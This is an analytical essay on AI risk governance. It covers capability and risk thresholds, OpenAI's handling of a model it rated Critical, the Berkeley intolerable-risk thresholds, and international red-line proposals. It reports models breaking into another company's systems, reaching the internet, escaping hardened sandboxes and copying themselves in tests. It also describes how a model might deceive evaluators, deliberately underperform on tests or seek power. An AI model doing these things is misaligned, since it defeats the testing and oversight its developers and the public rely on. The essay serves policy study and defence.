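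OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, the level at which its framework called for a halt, when one of its models broke into another company's systems. This happened partly because internal tests lacked some of the protections that customers' versions have. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. A capability threshold that mainly governs release does little to prevent accidents during internal testing.

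The Astra case is a better test of the framework because this time a model reached the highest threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level. Two days later, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). It restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools and acknowledged that this would also hinder some legitimate security work.

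OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its own rule was to "halt further development". On 18 August some training and testing was continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI could argue that the rule applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that the new controls were those safeguards. This reading is reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the standard itself and decided that it had met it within about a month of first suspecting that the model was Critical. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August, when Astra might already have reached it, the company was still describing the update as future work.

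The threshold prompted OpenAI to warn the public within a day of reaching its preliminary conclusion, to monitor every use of Astra with tools and to delay work that was not secure enough. The company estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It might have been slower to take these steps if it had not published a definition in advance. But the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework required more protection and did not keep a model of that kind off the market.

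In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause did not involve a published capability threshold.

While that pause was under way, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear operators prepare, though OpenAI thought it would be hard to match their rigour. A company would then need evidence to continue training, rather than needing evidence to stop, as it does under a capability threshold.

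OpenAI then rebuilt its training environment to run offline and set its strongest models to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. By November, training ran without an internet connection, and a job would stop automatically if monitors detected a model online. Staff could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is much easier to tell whether a model has reached the internet than whether it could attack "many hardened real-world critical systems". But this kind of trigger works only after the model has got past at least one barrier.

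## How can an intolerable level of risk be stated and measured?

A rule against intolerable risk works only if someone can tell when a model breaks it. AI developers and regulators set limits on three things: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and how likely it is to cause a given harm. Computing power is the easiest to measure but is the weakest indicator of danger. People ultimately care about the likelihood of harm, which nobody can measure directly.

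### Compute, capability and risk

Suppose a company is developing a model that criminals might use for ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. A compute threshold might apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A capability threshold might apply if the model can break into more than half of a set of test networks without help. A risk threshold might forbid the company to raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by more than one percentage point. (The figures are invented.)

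A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. But it is too crude a proxy for risk to show which models are intolerable.

Testers can measure a model's hacking skills directly, so a capability threshold is closer to the harm, though still a stand-in for it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is therefore hard to justify a particular safeguard, since the threshold isn't tied to any concrete accident or attack. A model may also score higher if testers word the instructions differently, allow more attempts or provide better tools. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a test of skill.

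A risk threshold also covers the attackers, their targets and the damage, and allows comparisons between very different dangers. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, whichever part of the aircraft fails. But to apply its own threshold, the AI company would have to estimate how many gangs will use its model, whom they will attack and how well the victims will defend themselves.

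### Working back from risk to capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. To set a risk threshold, a company must first decide how much danger it is willing to accept, which it might never state if it started from capabilities. It can then apply the same standard to ransomware, pathogens and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But the likelihood of an AI-assisted catastrophe is hard to estimate because there are no records of past ones from which to calculate a rate. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to choose favourable assumptions, which are hard to disprove with so little data.

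Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company should set risk thresholds, use them to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, the company could use risk thresholds more directly in those decisions.

In an example, again with invented numbers, 20 gangs attempt a certain kind of attack each year. Each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year. The company decides that its model may add no more than 0.1 a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate can rise to 1.5%, because 20 × 1.5% is 0.3. Security experts then judge what score on a hacking test would correspond to that success rate, and the company adopts that score as its capability threshold.

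The threshold limits the risk only if the number of attempts stays the same. If the model makes the attack so easy that 40 gangs try it, the expected number of successes at 1.5% is 0.6. The model has then added four times the permitted risk without exceeding the permitted score. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, allow for this by estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

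Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit should be stricter if it covers a shorter period or if the company has considered fewer scenarios. For example, a company that has examined only three ways its model might contribute to a pandemic needs a stricter limit to account for the ones it has missed.

### The Berkeley definition of intolerable risk

In February 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published thresholds for companies and governments to consider. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risks much more broadly than most companies do. Its definition includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause may be deliberate misuse, a malfunction or a chain of events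 that nobody intended.

An earlier draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, the researchers added harms that build gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses from automation. The addition was justified because a company that looks only for sudden disasters could miss a hiring system that keeps a minority out of work for ten years.

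Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and they allow developers to weigh risks against benefits only below that level. A rule that strict needs a precise definition, but this one is broad, and people disagree about which changes in social norms are unwelcome. Some people might see widespread use of AI companions as a disaster, for instance, while others might find it comforting.

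The researchers recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, each with a safety margin, rather than assigning a probability to each outcome. A threshold should apply when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model if it turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests.

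They also think some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users could easily get around nearly all the safeguards available at the time. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, because better filters would not make a model that crosses such a threshold acceptable.

Raman and colleagues do not want every detectable increase in risk to count as intolerable. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests, since cruder tests would be less likely to detect an increase.

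### Weapons, deception and discrimination

The Berkeley report proposes thresholds for eight categories of risk. Those for weapons, deception and discrimination require very different kinds of evidence.

**Weapons.** Under the report's definition, a model poses an intolerable risk if it gives someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack substantially more help than sources such as the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. Testers can check this with an uplift study, in which volunteers plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and the model, and experts score the plans.

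Raman and colleagues suggest that the model crosses the line if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy or completeness of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- takes a novice at least halfway to the level of an expert, provided this is a gain of at least 10 points.

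They chose uplift studies because estimates of rare catastrophes are unreliable. They mention a Gryphon Scientific study which estimated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. A regulator with a limit of once in 5,000 years could not tell from this range whether the laboratories were safe enough. Other experts also disputed the assumptions behind it.

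An uplift study is more practical, but even when it produces a probability, it does not measure risk, because it leaves out how many people will attempt an attack and how many would die. The 25-point limit is also lenient when the initial chance of success is low. A model that raised that chance from 1% to 21% would stay below the limit, although an attempt would be 21 times as likely to succeed.

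**Deception.** A model is intolerable under the report's second threshold if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. This matters for every other threshold that relies on tests, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test about pathogens, appear safe, and then help a terrorist after its release.

Since methods for detecting deception were immature, Raman and colleagues tentatively suggest testing whether a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability a deceptive model would need. A model that guesses at random would tell a test from real use 50% of the time. They set the limit at 60%, unless there is strong evidence that the model's goals are sound. They admit that a model could defeat this test too, by answering at random even when it can tell the difference.

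The 60% limit may already be out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A regulator that applied the limit strictly might have to reject models that millions of people already use, even without evidence that those models had deceived anyone. But if it ignored the limit, it would have less reason to trust the results of its other tests.

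**Discrimination.** A model crosses this threshold if its bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and it produces substantially different outcomes for different groups. The report recommends regular audits that compare the groups over time. As a rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between two groups' outcomes suggests little disparity. If a bank's model approved 45% of loan applications from one group and 60% from another, the ratio would be 0.75, and the auditors should investigate.

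An auditor can calculate that ratio from a few thousand real decisions, whereas a model's biological risk has to be judged before any real attack occurs. But the ratio depends on how the bank uses the model, so the developer may not be able to measure it before release. It can also hide discrimination within a group, such as against older women, when the figures for women as a whole look fine. And "acceptable industry standards" are a poor benchmark if the whole industry is biased.

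### When an estimate straddles the limit

Even with a clear threshold and a good test, a company still has to decide which number to compare with the limit. In a hypothetical example, a company decides that its model may raise the success rate on a dangerous laboratory task by at most 5 percentage points. An uplift study estimates an increase of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7. The interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the results reasonably well.

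On the same study results, the model passes if the company uses the average, because 3 is less than 5, but fails if the company uses the upper end of the interval, because 7 is more than 5. The company could also truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant increase, since the interval includes zero, but this would be misleading because the results are also compatible with an increase of 7 points.

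Raman and colleagues say that either rule may be suitable, depending on the study's design, but that an interval overlapping the limit should lead to more testing with a larger sample. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of volunteers. With five times as many volunteers and the same estimate of 3 points, it would run from about 1.2 to 4.8, and the model would pass under both rules.

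Using the upper end gives the company a reason to pay for the larger study. But a harmless model can then fail merely because the study was small, which is a real loss if the model would have been useful. When the risk is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, holding back a harmless model for a few months is probably a better mistake than releasing a dangerous one. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, while a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first.

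AI companies' frameworks differ in how much of a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins.

### How small increases add up

Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the test. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

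Suppose a company allows each new model to be at most 25% riskier than the one before. It releases ten models in succession, each 20% riskier than the last, and all ten pass. But the increases compound, so after ten releases the risk is 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times what it was at the start. If the yearly chance of some disaster began at 1 in 1,000, it is now about 1 in 160. If the company had instead capped the risk at double the original level, the fourth model would have failed.

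The main criticism of marginal risk is that if developers compare each new model with existing ones, each can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope", and are especially worried about models that anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw the earlier ones either. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

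Comparing a model with a competitor's is also difficult. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that wants to relax its safeguards on this basis needs to know what the rival model can do and how well the rival protects it, but competitors may keep this secret. Even if the company judges both correctly, relaxing its own safeguards may increase the total risk. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and an attacker may be able to combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

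Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger if companies make allowance for models they expect rivals to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

There is still a good case for using marginal risk, because it is usually easier to measure than total risk and concerns what the company can change. If the danger of ransomware were already above the tolerable level before a new model arrived, a limit on total risk would rule out every model, including one that was useless to criminals. Blocking a model that only repeats what people can easily find elsewhere would deprive its users of the benefits and protect almost nobody.

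Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk that AI causes, for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control. They also want this increase expressed in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Other industries use marginal risk in a way that avoids compounding. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. A railway that follows this principle can replace its signals ten times without becoming more dangerous, because the permitted increase is zero. Risk compounded across the ten AI models because the company allowed an increase each time and then measured the next increase from the new, higher level.

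A company could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and limiting the total increase in risk since then. But the baseline gets harder to measure over time. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers might then have to rely on experiments in which some volunteers work without AI. A fixed baseline also doesn't tell a company what to do if its competitors have already raised the risk by the permitted amount. Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce the overall risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which no company can do alone.

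### What risk models still lack

Researchers are trying to make risk estimates good enough to support thresholds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which researchers choose a scenario, such as a gang attacking small businesses with ransomware, and divide it into steps. They use historical data and expert advice to estimate how often each step would succeed without AI. Experts then judge how a model's test scores should change these estimates, and a computer simulates the attack many times to produce a range for the expected yearly damage.

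*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) favors broad bands, each covering perhaps a tenfold range of likelihood or severity, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. Bands show uncertainty that an exact figure would hide, but if a limit falls inside a band, the assessor can't tell whether the model's risk is above or below the limit.

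In 2026, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to identify gaps in AI risk models. The most basic gap is that the models can't be fully validated. An insurer can check its model of flood damage against past floods, but the AI disasters that matter most have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by running an experiment on how much AI helps novice hackers with a particular task, but they can't check its overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

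The estimates may also be too low, because researchers can study only some of the ways a disaster might happen. An estimate that covers five kinds of attack, for example, is a lower bound on the risk from all kinds. An estimate above the limit can therefore show that a model is too dangerous, but one below it can't show that the model is safe enough.

Most models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If an AI system that can do one step can always do the others, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Real cases probably lie in between, since a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. But modelling the connections between steps quickly gets complicated, because five steps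 form ten pairs and ten steps form 45.

Another weakness is that a typical model describes one attack against one fixed set of defences. Defenders adapt, attackers change their tactics and AI developers release new systems, so an estimate may be out of date within months. The workshop participants mostly wanted researchers to update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, not just once a year. They worried that the field had too few resources to keep up.

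The inputs to these risk estimates are also weak. Benchmark scores measure only what a model can do, so researchers ask experts to estimate how often criminals will use those abilities and how much damage will result. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons to do this well. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which is cheaper. But this relies on AI to estimate the dangers of AI, and a future model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give biased answers.

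Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to combine different risks into a judgement about a whole model. It is unclear how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against a near certainty of some discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may add to the expected harm. Someone would still have to set the budget and express very different harms in the same unit.

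Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to need several models of each risk, much as weather forecasters combine predictions. They also want independent evaluators to check the models, and warn that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it also sells services. Two models might give very different figures for the yearly damage from cyberattacks but both predict that monitoring users would reduce it more than filtering answers would. A company could use that shared prediction to choose a safeguard, but not to show that the remaining risk was below a limit.

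## Which red lines have scientists and campaigners proposed?

Nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to hold a company to a limit on it. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on red lines instead, which are things that AI systems must never do or that people must never do with them. The best-known appeals are a statement from Beijing in March 2024, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 and a statement against superintelligence a month later.

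### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, they agreed on a set of red lines and presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and senior people from two Chinese AI companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

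IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines and leaves room for more:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** an AI system must not have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban extends to creating new systems that are at least as capable.
- **Power seeking:** a system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
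- **Assisting weapon development:** a system should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** a system should not be able to carry out, on its own, "cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception:** a system should not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

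The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a model that could copy itself would cross one even if it never made a copy. The line on power seeking forbids actions, so a model that could seize power would not cross it unless it tried to.

The line on replication requires both human approval and human help. A company that let an AI model design its successor unaided would cross it, even if the company's board had approved the project. OpenAI's framework instead treats fully automated AI research as a reason for stronger protections.

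To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain computing power or capability thresholds. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

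In Shanghai in July 2025, IDAIS scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Their 2026 London declaration focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year.

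### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call. It had more than 200 prominent supporters at its launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website now lists over 300, along with more than 90 organisations.

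Some signatories work for the companies that the red lines would restrict. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not bind their employers.

By late November, governments looked unlikely to meet the Call's end-of-2026 deadline for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

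The Call does not set out specific red lines. The organisers give examples on their website but endorse none of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked this approach. The criticism is partly fair, since almost anyone can support a ban on "universally unacceptable risks" without agreeing on what those risks are. A detailed list would probably have attracted fewer signatures, but governments would have learned more about which limits each signatory supported.

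The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a consensus, because people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favour them. Agreeing that cyberattacks are a problem is also much easier than agreeing on which hacking abilities a model should be allowed to have.

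### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

The campaign divides its examples into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems, a distinction that the World Economic Forum (2025) had also made earlier that year. The forbidden uses include:

- giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring, which the EU's AI Act already partly bans;
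- deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human;
- generating child sexual abuse material.

The behaviours include an AI system helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation. The campaign also suggests a "termination principle", which would forbid developers from building a system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

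The same harm can call for both types of limit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that governments could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and also require an AI assistant to refuse to track a neighbour's movements, even if its user wanted help with home security.

Limits on use mostly bind the people who deploy a system, and a court can enforce them by examining what those people did. Limits on behaviour require the developer to show before release that the system will not misbehave. Governments have found limits on use easier to impose. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that prohibitions in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a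 system can do. They point out that enforcement then has to wait for harm. Waiting may be tolerable when the harm comes from a misleading chatbot, but not when it is an engineered pandemic.

The campaign's wording does not always distinguish between what a system does and what it is able to do. Its example on self-copying would forbid systems "capable of" copying themselves without authorisation, even if they reliably refuse to. A red line that covered only behaviour would allow those systems. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions, because the stricter one might rule out models already in use.

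### A ban on building superintelligence

Another proposal would ban an entire class of AI system. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word for AI that far surpasses every human at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

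The signatories disagree about much else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

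Under this proposal, a developer would cross the line by building superintelligence, even if nobody used it. The advantage is that safety would not depend on testing a finished system, which might deceive its testers or escape. But regulators would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded, and nobody knows exactly how much computing power or which methods superintelligence would require.

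*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that such a ban restrict research as well as large-scale training, because better methods could let developers build more capable systems with the same computers. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, would remain legal. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Restricting research would also be much more intrusive than banning social scoring, because governments would need to monitor what scientists study.

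Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Like the companies' promises in Seoul, it would allow a dangerous system once the danger had been dealt with well enough, but the company building the system would not make that judgement. The statement does not specify who would determine whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

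The Future of Life Institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the current, unregulated development of AI. The rest did not necessarily oppose a race, since some may have had no opinion or wanted only light regulation.

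### The argument for an international agreement

Campaigners for red lines roughly argue that AI could cause irreversible harms that cross borders, so no country can protect itself alone. They say that companies cannot be relied on to hold back voluntarily while they compete, and that states have banned dangerous technologies before, so they should be able to do it again.

The claim about irreversible harm is strongest for pandemics and loss of control. A fine cannot stop a pathogen that is already spreading, and a developer cannot recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves on small devices, and that such a system "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

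Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged it "weakly plausible" that people could lose control of AI. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The review covered models only up to mid-2025, and many of the studies used artificial settings that might not reflect real use.

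Other examples on the campaign's list do not fit the argument from irreversibility. A government can abolish a social scoring scheme and at least partly compensate its victims. The good reasons to ban social scoring concern people's rights, as in the EU's AI Act, and would apply even if a government could undo all the damage.

The claim that harms cross borders also holds for some red lines more than others. Malware and pathogens spread internationally, but a country can ban social scoring at home without waiting for a treaty. It has less power over how foreign companies train their models. Schwab and colleagues note that most leading models come from the United States and China, while the risks are global. An agreement between those two countries could therefore do much more to prevent dangerous training than a treaty that neither would join.

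The record on voluntary limits is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, partly because its competitors would have carried on. But the Global Call's organisers point out that early that year the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to uphold the same limits.

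Anthropic risked losing one customer by keeping those restrictions, but a pause could have made it fall behind the leading developers. Companies may therefore keep voluntary limits that do little harm to their business but drop those that would decide which company leads. This supports the campaigners' case, because the limits that would set companies back most are the ones that would need a binding agreement.

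### What past bans achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention is among the best precedents on the campaign's list. It took effect in 1997, and its own inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Chemical weapons have largely disappeared from the world's arsenals, though the treaty did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using them.

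The campaign also counts the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because rival powers negotiated it during the Cold War. But the treaty, which took effect in 1975, did not stop the Soviet Union, which had ratified it, from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, the largest in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

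Unlike the chemical weapons convention, the biological weapons convention has no inspectors. Chemical weapons were also easier to ban because the United States and Russia, which held most of them, already wanted to get rid of theirs. AI is harder to inspect because the same model can design medicines and poisons, which makes a laboratory's purpose difficult to see from outside. It is also harder to ban because the leading countries regard it as increasingly valuable.

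The campaign's launch release cites human cloning as a second precedent. But the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning is not binding, and governments settled for it after failing to agree on a treaty.

The campaign also argues that smaller countries can create binding rules without the great powers, as they did with the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons. Such treaties can stigmatize a weapon, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, so it has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States would have a similar weakness. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

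### Are the lines too vague?

Several of the proposed red lines depend on words that people could interpret very differently. The Beijing statement, for instance, would prohibit AI systems from "unduly" increasing their power. An AI agent that rents an extra server to finish a customer's work faster gains some power, but few people would call that undue.

The post on the OECD's website suggests that policymakers could make such lines more precise by first describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. For power seeking, the post tentatively proposes banning actions that substantially increase a system's ability to achieve goals in future. This is clearer, but the ban might still apply to the agent with the extra server. Self-copying is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

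Vagueness is a good reason not to enforce a red line until it is defined, but a weaker reason not to negotiate one, since lawyers and scientists usually work out definitions during negotiations. But if the final treaty still contained the word "unduly", each government could decide for itself whether its own companies had complied.

### Can anyone verify compliance?

Verification involves two separate problems. A developer has to show that its system will not cross a line, and governments have to check that other countries are not secretly breaking the agreement.

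Supporters of red lines acknowledge that compliance is hard to prove. The OECD post concludes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within the limits, because the models' inner workings are obscure and users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a model onto the open internet just to see whether it can escape control.

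The post's answer is that developers who cannot prove their systems safe should go back and design safer ones, just as nuclear operators must show that a failure is extremely unlikely before they start a reactor. This position is coherent, but a government that applied it strictly might have to keep most of today's leading models off the market. Campaigners who present red lines as a minimum that everyone can accept should admit that red lines with this burden of proof could ban much of the current technology.

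Checking on other countries may be more practical, at least for very large projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verification should make cheating many times more expensive, so that it is no longer worthwhile even if it remains possible. For example, verification could make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so a run that would normally take three months would take more than 25 years.

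*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, so that one may catch a violation that another misses. They include protection for whistleblowers, who could report violations that instruments don't detect. But the methods are meant for AI that uses large amounts of computing power, so they would do little against the danger Anthropic warned about, a small model that copies itself from one cheap device to another.

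### Would red lines freeze the technology?

Another worry is that an international agreement would stop useful innovation or be out of date before it took effect. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helps run the Future of Life Institute, was asked about innovation at a meeting during the 2025 UN General Assembly. He replied that "unregulated, unbridled AI development" is not the same as progress, and pointed to nuclear diplomacy, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*.

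Aguirre is right that people can choose which technologies to pursue, but his answer does not establish how much they would lose by adopting a particular red line. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would deprive almost nobody of a useful product, while a ban on models that can find and exploit software flaws would also hinder the security researchers who use them to repair those flaws.

A treaty can adapt to new technology if its drafters plan for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, not just by name, so it covers nerve agents that nobody has invented yet. An AI treaty could similarly forbid AI models that help people make biological weapons and leave the tests for this to a technical body, which would update them as models improved. Governments would then have to trust that body not to loosen the limits gradually under pressure from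 industry.

### Have models already crossed the lines?

A red line is much less useful if models have already crossed it. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had found several models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests. This appears to cross the Beijing line on replication, which forbids the ability itself.

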